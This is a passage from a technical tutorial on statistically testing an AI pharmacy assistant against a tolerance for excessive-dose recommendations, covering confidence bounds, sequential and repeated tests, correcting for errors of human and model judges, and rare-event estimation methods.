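Suppose the team finds 8 excessive doses in 10,000 answers. The observed rate is 0.08%, which is below the tolerance of 0.1%. But the upper bound is 14.4/10,000, or 0.144%, so the true rate could be well above the tolerance. An assistant with a true rate of 0.12% would produce nine or fewer violations in 24% of such tests, and would pass each of those tests if the team compared only the observed rate with the tolerance. The upper bound is within the tolerance only if the 10,000 answers contain four or fewer violations.

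In *Performance Assessment of Near-Perfect Machines*, Haralick (1989) examined the policy of accepting an inspection machine if its observed error rate is at or below the limit. He assumed that, before the test, every error rate across a wide range was equally likely. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, if a machine makes at most one error in 10,000 trials, there is only a 45% chance that its true error rate is within the limit. The chance rises to 59% for at most two errors in 20,000 trials and to 83% for at most ten in 100,000.

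Showing that a rate is below a limit is much easier than measuring the rate. McGrath and Burke calculate that estimating a rate of 1 in 1,000 to within 40% takes between 24,000 and 34,000 cases, depending on the type of interval.

### Intervals based on the normal distribution

The interval in most introductory textbooks treats the observed rate *p̂* as though it followed a bell-shaped normal distribution. Its 95% version is

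*p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*)

With no violations, *p̂* is zero, so both ends of the interval are zero. By this formula, checking a single answer and finding it acceptable would prove that the assistant never fails.

The formula is also unreliable when there are a few violations. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports how often a nominal 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.5%. It does so 94.5% of the time with 591 cases, but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because exactly one violation is found about 15% of the time, and the interval for that result no longer includes the true rate. Its upper limit is 0.5006% with 591 cases and 0.4997% with 592.

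This error can lead to false passes. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1%, and the pharmacy team checks 3,000 answers and finds one excessive dose. The assistant would pass using the one-sided normal bound, which is 0.088%, but not using the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is 0.158%. An assistant whose true violation rate equals the tolerance would pass the normal-based test about 20% of the time instead of 5%.

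Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found a milder version of this problem in simulated tests of language models. They drew the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100%, so few of their simulated models had rates near zero. Even so, 95% normal intervals from 100 questions contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the *Wilson interval*, another approximation that is much more accurate near zero, or a Bayesian interval. They consider Clopper–Pearson intervals too conservative, meaning wider than necessary.

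This is good advice for comparing models. For a release decision, it matters more that a Wilson interval's confidence is correct only on average and can fall below the stated level at a particular violation rate. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound would fall to 0.1% after 2,703 answers without a violation, and an assistant at the 0.1% tolerance would pass that test 6.7% of the time. With the Clopper–Pearson bound, an assistant at the tolerance never has more than a 5% chance of passing. This bound is also only slightly conservative when the team chooses *n* to fit the tolerance, since an assistant at 0.1% passes the test of 2,995 answers almost exactly 5% of the time.

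### The cost to good products

The zero-failure test rejects many products that are safe enough. An assistant that recommends an excessive dose in one of every 2,000 answers, half the tolerated rate, has only a 22% chance of giving 2,995 answers without a violation (0.9995²⁹⁹⁵). At a tenth of the tolerated rate, it has a 74% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, its violation rate would have to be about 1/58 of the tolerated rate.

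*Reliability Test Planning for Mean Time Between Failures* (Kensler, 2014) describes the same problem in the testing of US military equipment. A popular rule is to test for three times the required average time between failures and allow one failure, which gives 80% confidence. In Kensler's example, an imaginary drone must average at least 100 hours between failures. If it actually averages 200 hours, it passes the 300-hour test only 56% of the time. It would have to average 364 hours to pass 80% of the time.

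The remedy is a longer test that allows more failures. A 908-hour test that allows up to six failures gives the same 80% confidence, but the 200-hour drone now passes it 83% of the time. Kensler argues that making equipment far better than required almost certainly costs more than testing it longer.

The pharmacy team can plan its test in the same way. It first chooses a violation rate at which an assistant should pass, such as half the tolerance, and how likely such an assistant should be to pass. For each number of allowed violations, the team then finds the test size *n* that gives 95% confidence and calculates the probability that an assistant with the chosen rate would pass. It stops at the smallest test for which this probability is high enough.

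| Violations allowed | Cases needed for a 0.1% tolerance | Chance of passing at half the tolerance | Chance of passing at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 19,400 | 82% | over 99.9% |

In every row, an assistant whose violation rate equals the tolerance passes about 5% of the time. If a team expects its assistant's rate to be a tenth of the tolerance, allowing a single violation greatly improves its chance of passing. If the rate is only half the tolerance, the team needs more than six times as many cases as in the zero-failure test to have a good chance of passing. At one answer a minute, a pharmacist would need about 270 hours to review the extra 16,400 answers, but this may cost less than repairing an assistant that was already safe enough.

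### Haralick's acceptance test

The tests in the table fix the risk of a false pass and then reduce the risk of a false failure by adding cases. Haralick instead looks for a test that treats the buyer and the seller of a machine equally. For the buyer, he calculates the chance that a machine that passed is over the limit. For the seller, he calculates the chance that a machine within the limit fails. Assuming again that every error rate in a range is equally likely beforehand, the two chances are equal when the test allows

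*n* × *t* − 1

errors, which is one fewer than a machine exactly at the limit would make on average. The size of the two risks then depends only on *n* × *t*. If this product is 10, each risk is 12.5%. If it is 20, each is 8.9%.

For the pharmacy's tolerance of 0.1%, Haralick's test allows nine violations in 10,000 answers or 19 in 20,000. This is far more lenient than a test with 95% confidence, which allows four in 10,000. An assistant exactly at the tolerance would pass Haralick's test 46% of the time. According to his tables, if only four violations are allowed, the chance that an accepted machine exceeds the tolerance falls to 0.9%, but half of the machines that meet the tolerance are rejected.

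Haralick's figures hardly change whether the range of possible error rates extends to twice the limit or ten times the limit, but they do depend on the assumption that rates are spread evenly. A team that repairs its assistant until it seems just good enough may produce versions whose rates cluster around the tolerance. Suppose half of its versions have a rate of 0.08% and half have 0.12%. If the test allows nine violations in 10,000 answers, 25% of the versions that pass are over the tolerance. Allowing only four reduces this to 7% but rejects 90% of the versions within the tolerance. Separating versions this close together requires a much larger test.

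The equal balance is a reasonable compromise between two companies negotiating a contract. It is harder to justify for the pharmacy, where a false failure wastes the chain's time and money but a false pass harms customers who took no part in the negotiation.

### Bayesian calculations

Haralick objects that a buyer would rather know the chance that a passing product meets the tolerance, and conventional confidence does not measure that chance. Calculating it requires a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes what the team believed about the violation rate before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test results to give an updated distribution, the *posterior*.

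Statisticians often use a beta distribution as the prior because the calculation is then simple. If the prior has parameters *a* and *b*, and the test finds *x* violations in *n* cases, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* + *x* and *b* + *n* − *x*. With a uniform prior (*a* = *b* = 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and no violations, the probability that the true rate exceeds *t* is

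(1 − *t*)ⁿ⁺¹

This is almost the same as the zero-failure formula, so 2,994 clean answers give a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%.

The agreement depends on the choice of prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) points out that statisticians use several supposedly uninformative priors that give very different results when a test finds no events. Under the Jeffreys prior (*a* = *b* = 0.5), about 1,920 clean answers would be enough, and an assistant exactly at the tolerance would pass that test 15% of the time. As *a* and *b* approach zero, the bound after any clean test also approaches zero.

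Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should use a prior that reflects what they know. Their example is a new contrast agent, a substance that patients receive before an X-ray or scan. The old agent caused serious reactions in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new agent had one. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The researchers instead chose a prior with an average of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate was below 0.75%. Their posterior bound was 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

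Most of that difference comes from the prior, a beta distribution with *a* = 0.042 and *b* = 27.96, chosen to fit the two requirements. It puts about half of its probability on rates below 1 in 500 million, which is a remarkably strong assumption about an untested drug. Other distributions would fit the same two requirements without this assumption, and they could give quite different bounds.

A similar choice of prior could determine whether the pharmacy's new version is released. With *a* = 1, the bound after a clean test is about 3/(*n* + *b*), so a prior with *b* = 2,000 would reduce the required test from 2,995 answers to 995. The team might justify this prior with 2,000 clean answers from the previous version, but that assumes the new version is at least as safe, which is what the test should establish.

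Winkler and colleagues also show that a high bound is not always the cautious choice. One co-author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. By the rule of three, the false-positive rate is at most 3 in 13,000. Using this bound as the rate gives a 1.8% chance that the girl had the disorder, while using the mean of a posterior that included medical experts' advice gives 5.3%. The pharmacy team would make a similar mistake if it compared its assistant with the upper bound on the telephone pharmacists' error rate, because the assistant would then look safer than it is.

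The Bayesian calculation is better for planning and for estimating how many customers an accepted assistant will harm, because it uses everything the team knows and gives the probability of each possible rate. A bound without a prior is safer for the release decision, because the company that chooses the prior also profits from the release. If the team does use a prior, it should write it down before the test and show how the result changes under a less favourable prior.

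### Looking at results during the test

Checking thousands of answers takes weeks, so the team will want to stop early if the result seems clear. Suppose it calculates the upper bound after every answer and stops as soon as the bound reaches 0.1%. The assistant can then pass after 2,995 answers with no violations, after about 4,740 with one, after about 6,300 with two, and so on. Each of these tests has a 5% chance of a false pass. The chance that at least one gives a false pass is higher, but less than the sum of the separate chances because the tests share data. An assistant exactly at the tolerance would pass at some point in the first 9,200 answers about 12% of the time, and would eventually pass if the test had no time limit.

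A *sequential test* allows early stopping without this problem. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the classic version during the Second World War. The team picks two violation rates, such as the tolerance of 0.1% and a good rate of 0.05%, and tracks how many times more likely the results so far are under the good rate than under the tolerance. This *likelihood ratio* starts at 1. Each clean answer multiplies it by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each violation multiplies it by 0.0005/0.001, or one half.

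The team could pass the assistant if the ratio reaches 20 and fail it if the ratio drops to one fifth. For an assistant exactly at the tolerance, the average of the ratio over all possible results is always 1. Such an assistant therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever passing, however often the team checks the ratio. For the same reason, an assistant at the good rate has at most a 1 in 5 chance of failing.

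Under these rules, the assistant passes after 5,987 answers with no violations. Each violation adds about 1,390 answers to that requirement, and the assistant fails at once if a third violation occurs within the first 940 answers. An assistant whose violation rate is a tenth of the tolerance would need about 7,000 answers on average, compared with 19,400 for the fixed test that gives similar protection against false failures. But if an assistant's rate is near 0.07%, the ratio could stay between the limits for a very long time, so the team should also set a maximum number of answers.

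### Several criteria at once

The effect of testing several criteria depends on whether the product must meet all of them or only one. If the assistant must pass ten tests at 95% confidence, one for each critical condition, the chance of a false pass is still at most 5%, because an assistant that exceeds one of the tolerances would have to pass the test for that condition, which happens at most 5% of the time.

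The chance of a false failure grows with the number of conditions tested. Suppose there are ten conditions, the assistant's violation rate for each is a tenth of the tolerance, and violations of different conditions are unrelated. The assistant has a 74% chance of passing a single zero-failure test of 2,995 answers, but only a 5% chance of passing all ten. If each test uses about 4,740 answers and allows one violation, the chance of passing all ten is 42%. A team with many conditions therefore needs larger tests, although it can use the same answers to test every condition.

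The opposite problem occurs when one pass is enough. If the team tests 20 customer groups and opens the assistant to every group that passes, and all 20 are exactly at the tolerance, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass. The usual correction is to divide the accepted risk of a false pass by the number of tests. For 20 groups, this sets the risk at 0.25% per test, and each group would need 5,989 clean answers instead of 2,995.

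Adding up the bounds for separate conditions exaggerates the total risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three gives pessimistic estimates, and that combining several of them makes the result more pessimistic still. If 3,000 answers violate none of ten conditions, the violation rate for each condition has an upper bound of 0.1%, and the ten bounds add up to 1%. But the same 3,000 answers contain no violation of any kind, so the bound on the total rate is also 0.1%.

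### Retesting

A team whose assistant fails will usually repair it and test it again. If each attempt uses fresh questions and has a 5% chance of a false pass, an assistant that remains exactly at the tolerance will pass at least one of five attempts with probability

1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.226

or about 23%. After 14 attempts, it would be more likely than not to have passed. Reusing the old questions would be worse, because the team has seen the violations among them and repaired exactly those.

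Customers are exposed to whichever version finally passes, so the relevant risk is the chance that the team releases a bad version at any point in the whole series of attempts. The team could object that each repair creates a new product, which should get its own test at the normal confidence. That is correct for any one version, and if the repairs work, later versions are more likely to deserve a pass. But the team can't assume that its repairs work, since the new test has to show that they do.

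To limit that risk to 5%, the team can allow a 2.5% chance of a false pass on the first attempt and 1.25% on the second, halving the chance for each later attempt. The total chance of a false pass then stays below 5% however many attempts the team makes. The zero-failure test requires 3,688 answers on the first attempt, 4,380 on the second and 5,073 on the third. Each attempt needs about 693 more answers than the one before, which is a modest increase and gives the team a reason to investigate a failure properly before trying again.

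If the team has not changed the assistant, it should not discard the first result. Suppose one of the 2,995 answers was a violation and the team suspects bad luck. Starting again from zero would raise the total chance of a false pass to almost 10%. If the team had planned from the start to check another 2,995 answers after a single violation, and to pass the assistant only if all of those were clean, the chance would be 5.75%. Slightly larger samples would bring it back to 5%.

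### Pass, fail or not enough evidence

An assistant that does not pass may still be within the tolerance. To check whether it has exceeded the tolerance, the team also needs a lower confidence bound, the rate at which *x* or more violations would occur only 5% of the time. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, the lower bound on a defect rate is 9.577%, which is below the limit of 10%, so the data do not show that the rate is over the limit. They also do not show that it is within the limit.

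The whole procedure for the pharmacy's tolerance of 0.1% could run as follows.

1. Before testing, the team writes down the critical condition, the tolerance, the confidence, the number of questions, the rule for stopping and the number of earlier attempts.
2. It draws new questions that nobody has used to build or repair the assistant.
3. Pharmacists check every answer, and the team counts the violations without removing any as flukes.
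4. If the upper bound is at or below the tolerance, the assistant passes.
5. If the lower bound is above the tolerance, the assistant fails.
6. In every other case, there is not enough evidence.

For a first attempt with 95% confidence in each direction, the outcomes depend on the number of violations in this way:

| Questions | Pass | Not enough evidence | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 1 to 6 | 7 or more |
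| 10,000 | 0 to 4 | 5 to 15 | 16 or more |
| 20,000 | 0 to 12 | 13 to 28 | 29 or more |

If the assistant fails, the team has to repair it or restrict its use, because more questions would probably only confirm the result. If there is not enough evidence to pass or fail it, the team can extend the test if its plan allowed for that, or run a larger one that counts as another attempt. Until then, the team does not release the assistant, since the criterion requires evidence that the rate is low enough, not merely a lack of evidence that it is too high. With 15 violations in 10,000 answers, the likeliest violation rate is 0.15%, which is above the tolerance, so repairs are a better use of the team's time than more testing. With five, the likeliest rate is half the tolerance, and a larger test would probably pass the assistant as it is.

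## Errors in judging whether a violation occurred

The acceptance tests above assume that the judge recognises every violation and never flags a good answer. Real judges, including the pharmacists, make both kinds of mistake. Pharmacists are also expensive, so a team may want a language model to check the answers. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, an image-sharing site, uses a language model to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. The model labels more than a million items a day, and each label costs about 95% less than one from a human reviewer.

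A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of violations it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of good answers it flags. Suppose the pharmacy assistant's true violation rate is 0.1%, exactly at the tolerance, and a model judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The expected results for 100,000 answers are as follows.

| | Violations | Good answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
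| Flagged | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The violation rate measured using the judge is 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only 8% of the judge's flags are real violations. A flawless assistant would score 1.00% and one that violates at twice the tolerated rate would score 1.18%, so the score depends far more on the judge than on the assistant.

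False alarms cause most of the error in the measured rate because good answers vastly outnumber violations. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the measured rate by at most a tenth. But Dobi and colleagues calculate that when 0.1% of views are violations, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest therefore adjusts its instructions to the model to minimise false alarms while keeping sensitivity high enough.

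Some judges have much higher false-alarm rates. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safeguards for models that process audio, compared a model judge's verdicts with people's on 500 answers. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. At these error rates, the judge would flag 14% of the pharmacy assistant's answers, and only about 1 flag in 140 would be correct. In all 43 false alarms, the tested model had refused a request and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. A judge of dosing answers could similarly flag a warning because it repeats a customer's excessive dose.

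Studies often summarise a judge by its *agreement*, the share of cases in which it and a person give the same label. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a model judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.37% of 3,864 items. Agreement that high would not show that a judge can detect a rare violation, because a judge that never flagged anything would agree with the pharmacists on 99.9% of answers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this. The judge in the table is right about 99% of answers but has a kappa of only 0.15. Kappa can be misleadingly low when most cases get the same label. Two clinicians in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) gave identical ratings 83% to 87% of the time, yet their kappa was between 0.00 and 0.18. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate are more useful than agreement or kappa,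 because a team can use them to correct the measured violation rate.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Write *v* for the true violation rate, *s* for the judge's sensitivity, *f* for its false-alarm rate and *r* for the share of answers it flags. Flags come from violations and from good answers, so

*r* = *sv* + *f*(1 − *v*)

Subtracting *f* from both sides gives *r* − *f* = (*s* − *f*)*v*, and therefore

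*v* = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* notes that it fails if *s* equals *f*, because a judge that flags violations and good answers equally often provides no information about the true rate. For the pharmacy assistant, the correction gives

(0.01089 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001

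which is the true rate of 0.1%.

The corrected rate is accurate only if the team knows the false-alarm rate almost exactly. If the team assumes 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate is 0.21%, more than twice the true rate. If it assumes 1.1%, the corrected rate is slightly negative. Researchers usually replace such results with zero, as *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* does. An error in sensitivity matters much less, since assuming 80% instead of 90% changes the corrected rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

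The team has to estimate the false-alarm rate from answers that pharmacists have also checked. With 3,000 good answers, the 95% margin of error is about 0.36 percentage points, more than three times the tolerance. Narrowing it to 0.02 points would take about 950,000 good answers, and if pharmacists checked that many, the team would no longer need the model.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build this uncertainty into a pass-or-fail test. They calculate the share of answers the judge would flag if the product were exactly at the tolerance. For the pharmacy, that share is 1.089%. They then subtract a margin for chance in both the flagged share and the judge's estimated error rates. Suppose the model judges a million answers, pharmacists check 3,000 and the sensitivity is known to be 90%. The margin is then about 0.30 points, so the assistant passes if the judge flags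 less than about 0.79%. Even a flawless assistant would pass only about 9% of the time, when the pharmacists' sample makes the false-alarm rate look too high. If the test instead used only the pharmacists' checks of the same 3,000 answers, they would find no violations and the flawless assistant would pass every time.

The method works better for common failures. In one setting that Feng and colleagues examine, with a tolerance of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 model labels, a good enough judge makes the test more likely to pass a safe product than the human labels alone would. Every practical method they tried still did worse than a test with perfectly known error rates, a difference they call the "Oracle Gap".

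*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of using the same human labels to estimate a violation rate. The labels can be used to estimate the rate directly, or to estimate a model judge's error rates and then correct an unlimited number of its judgements. If the judge correctly classifies 99% of violations and 99% of good answers, the corrected estimate varies less than the direct one only when the true violation rate is between about 1% and 99%. At a true rate of 0.1%, the judge would have to classify about 99.9% of both correctly for the corrected estimate to vary less.

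Correcting for a judge's errors is still much better than using its raw judgements. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, using 1,000 test cases and 200 human labels. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while intervals from the raw judgements almost never did. They also tested seven models as judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although one model was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

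### Error rates borrowed from other data

A team might reduce labeling by measuring the judge's error rates once and reusing them for each new version of its assistant. This works only if the rates stay the same. Suppose the judge's false-alarm rate is 1% on the old assistant but 0.9% on the new one, because the new one writes clearer answers. If the new version's true violation rate is 0.2%, the judge flags 1.08% of its answers, and correcting with the old error rates gives an estimate of 0.09%. The assistant would appear to meet its 0.1% tolerance even though its true violation rate is twice that.

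*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case with real models. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its raw judgements put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

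This judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, so the example is unusually severe. But using the same error rates for both models also produced a false difference in mathematics, where the judge was better and the two models were almost equally accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting a judge's error rates separately for each model, with confidence intervals.

False-alarm rates also vary between easy and difficult cases. In *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of faults in industrial machines, human reviewers had a false-alarm rate of 57.9% on hard cases. The researchers assumed rates of 5% to 10% for easier groups and corrected each group separately. Pinterest estimates the rate from its own data by sending a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured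 violation rate. By that rule, the pharmacy would need a judge with at most 1 false alarm in 10,000 good answers to report an uncorrected rate near 0.1%.

### Two-stage review

The team can remove false alarms by having pharmacists check every flagged answer. In the example, they would read 1,089 flagged answers and find 90 violations, whereas 1,089 randomly chosen answers would contain about one. Two-stage review therefore works well for finding faults to repair.

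Estimating the violation rate also requires a random sample of the unflagged answers, since the judge missed some violations. Suppose the pharmacists check 1,000 of the 98,911 unflagged answers, which contain 10 violations in total. About 90% of the time, the sample will include none of them, and the estimate will be 90 violations in 100,000 answers, or 0.09%. If the sample includes one, that answer represents about 99 unflagged answers, and the estimate rises to 0.19%.

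If a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers contains no violations, the upper confidence bound on their violation rate is about 0.3%, so the unflagged answers could contain nearly 300 violations. Adding the violations among the flagged answers brings the possible overall rate to almost 0.39%, nearly four times the tolerance. Even if the pharmacists found no violations among the flagged answers, they would still need to check almost 3,000 unflagged answers and find no violations to claim a rate below 0.1%, about as many as the zero-failure test requires without a model judge. The team can't use the judge's 90% sensitivity to avoid this work unless it has measured that figure on the same kind of answers.

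Human checks of the cases a model did not flag can matter more than checks of those it did. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined errors in a model's labels for LinkedIn records. In a pilot audit of 350 records, missed cases caused an estimated 91% of the bias in the later analysis, so the recommended next step was to check more unflagged records. After the researchers added a rule about locations, that share fell to 51%, and the recommended step became checking both groups.

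People may also be worse at spotting violations when they rarely see them. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, call this the prevalence effect. They ran a field experiment on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts, a type of immature blood cell. Reviewers also received feedback on images with known answers, and the experiment varied the share of these that showed blasts. They conclude that organisations can reduce misses by adjusting that share and by asking reviewers for probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels.

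The pharmacy's unflagged answers would contain about one violation in 10,000, so its reviewers might need similar help. The team could mix in answers known to contain excessive doses, which would also let it measure how many the pharmacists miss. If they miss one violation in five, a zero-failure test at the 0.1% tolerance needs 3,744 clean answers instead of 2,995.

### Prediction-powered inference

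Two-stage review uses the model to choose which answers people read. *Prediction-powered inference* instead uses many model judgements to improve an estimate from a smaller random sample of human labels. The basic estimate is

judge's rate on all answers + (human rate − judge's rate) on the labelled sample

Suppose pharmacists label 5,000 random answers and find 5 violations, while the judge flags 54 of the same answers. On this sample, the judge's rate is 0.98 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from its rate of 1.09% on all answers gives an estimated violation rate of about 0.11%. The team doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate separately, because the difference already accounts for both missed violations and false alarms.

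However, the number of false alarms in the labelled sample varies by chance. With seven more false alarms, the estimate would fall below zero. The basic method is about three times as variable here as dividing the pharmacists' 5 violations by 5,000.

A refinement called PPI++ reduces this problem by giving the judge less weight when it is less informative:

human rate + λ × (judge's rate on all answers − judge's rate on the labelled sample)

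With λ = 0, the estimate ignores the judge, and with λ = 1 it is the basic method. By the formula that Fiedler gives, the best λ for the pharmacy is approximately

*v*(1 − *v*)(*s* − *f*) / [*r*(1 − *r*)] = 0.08

so the judge has little influence. How much it helps depends on its false-alarm rate. The table assumes a true violation rate of 0.1%, a sensitivity of 90% and an unlimited number of model judgements.

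| False-alarm rate | Judge's uncorrected rate | Share of flags that are real | Random human labels equivalent to 5,000 labels plus the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09% | 8% | 5,400 |
| 0.1% | 0.19% | 47% | 8,700 |
| 0.01% | 0.10% | 90% | 26,000 |

These figures compare the variability of the estimates but do not guarantee an accurate confidence bound, since 5,000 answers would contain only about five violations. The savings are also easier to obtain for common events. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) combined three cheap model judges with human labels to estimate what share of a collection of news headlines was misinformation. Its method needed 616 human labels, compared with 742 for the next-best method. But 55% of the headlines were misinformation, and the target was an interval 10 percentage points wide, 100 times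 the pharmacy's tolerance.

Prediction-powered inference also requires the labelled sample to resemble the full set. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the two have different violation rates, even when the judge's error rates are the same in both. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate in that case. If the labels come from a random sample of the answers under test, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice. It was the most reliable of the methods Fiedler compared, although in the biology example it overestimated Gemma's lead, giving 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

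### Disagreement among experts

All these methods treat human labels as correct, but experts often disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether language models' answers met specific criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Differences between physicians, such as some being stricter than others, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. Most disagreements concerned borderline answers.

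Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This is a reason to write conditions that cover missing information, such as the pharmacy's rule that the lowest limit applies when the customer gives no age. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation, so clearer wording would not remove most disagreements.

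Even with a clear definition, experts can misjudge violations if they apply their own standards instead. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists classified 50 statements about cancer treatment. One matched the study's reference labels on all 50 and the other on 34. *OpenMTB-Audit* suggests that one may have followed the written definitions strictly while the other relied on preferred clinical practice. Similarly, a pharmacist might mark a dose as excessive because it seems unwise, even though the drug's label allows it.

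In *TAF-MED* (2026), two physicians gave the same label to 92.2% of 1,200 answers to people who planned to treat themselves. Of their 94 disagreements, 69 involved an intermediate category between safe and unsafe. In the other 25, one physician labeled the answer safe and the other labeled it unsafe. These 25 made up 2.1% of all answers, about 20 times the pharmacy's tolerance.

Disagreement on this scale can decide whether a product passes. Suppose two pharmacists check 10,000 of the assistant's answers. Both mark the same three as violations, and one marks four more. If a violation requires both votes, the count is three and the assistant passes, but if one vote is enough, the count is seven and there is not enough evidence to pass it. The team should choose the rule before the test. A third pharmacist can settle most disputes about doses by checking the drug's label.

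Experts can agree and still be wrong. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found that errors in the original reference answers had made four recent models look substantially less accurate at calculating medical scores. If pharmacists check doses from memory or an outdated leaflet, they may all make the same mistake.

### Shared blind spots

A model judge may miss the violations that the assistant is most likely to commit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors. Using one model's answers to grade another overestimated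 the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) found that models are also worse at judging answers to questions they cannot answer well themselves. A model acting as judge preferred the better of two answers 87.7% of the time when it could have improved the weaker answer without help, but only 72.2% of the time when it could not.

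Suppose that 60% of the pharmacy assistant's violations come from wrong maximum doses that the judge has also learned. If the judge misses all of these and catches 90% of the rest, its overall sensitivity is 36%. The team might not notice if it measured sensitivity with artificial errors, such as correct doses that pharmacists had doubled, because the judge would catch 90% of those. If the team then used 90% to correct for missed violations, it would estimate a violation rate of 0.04% when the true rate was 0.1%.

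Adding more model judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine on 1,000 items and estimated that it was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

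Choosing a more capable model does not guarantee accurate judgments. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) found that no general measure of ability consistently predicted how well a model judged safety. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), none of eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with physicians as well as physicians agreed with each other on all five clinical tasks.

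A better remedy is to give the judge information that the assistant lacks. A program could extract the medicine, age and dose from each answer and compare them with the current label, so the check would not depend on what any model remembers. It could still misread the age or match the wrong product, so the team would need to measure its errors too. Real violations from a random sample give the most reliable measure of sensitivity. Estimating a sensitivity near 90% to within 10 percentage points takes about 35 violations, and at a violation rate of 0.1%, pharmacists would have to read about 35,000 answers to find them.

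## Estimating violation rates too low for ordinary sampling

To meet its criterion for potentially lethal doses, the pharmacy team would have to check about 4.6 million answers and find no violation. *Rare-event estimation* methods estimate such low rates with fewer cases. Most test where violations are likely and then correct the estimate for that selection, while others extrapolate from cases that came close to a violation. All of them require some idea of where the violations are, and if that idea misses some violations, the estimate is usually too low.

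The choice of method depends on whether the violations come from rare inputs or are rare outputs to common inputs.

| Method | How it works | Access needed | Rarity addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling | Tests risky kinds of input more often and reweights the results | The product, and each kind's share of traffic | Inputs |
| Importance sampling of answers | Draws answers from an altered model and reweights them | The model's parameters | Outputs |
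| Extrapolation from the riskiest inputs | Fits a curve to the inputs most likely to fail | The chance of failure for each test input | Inputs, including those that fail only occasionally |
| Subset simulation | Multiplies the chances of successive steps towards failure | A score for closeness to failure, and a way to generate similar cases | Either |
| Importance sampling of inputs | Searches for inputs that cause failures and reweights them | The probability of each input, and usually the model's internals | Inputs |
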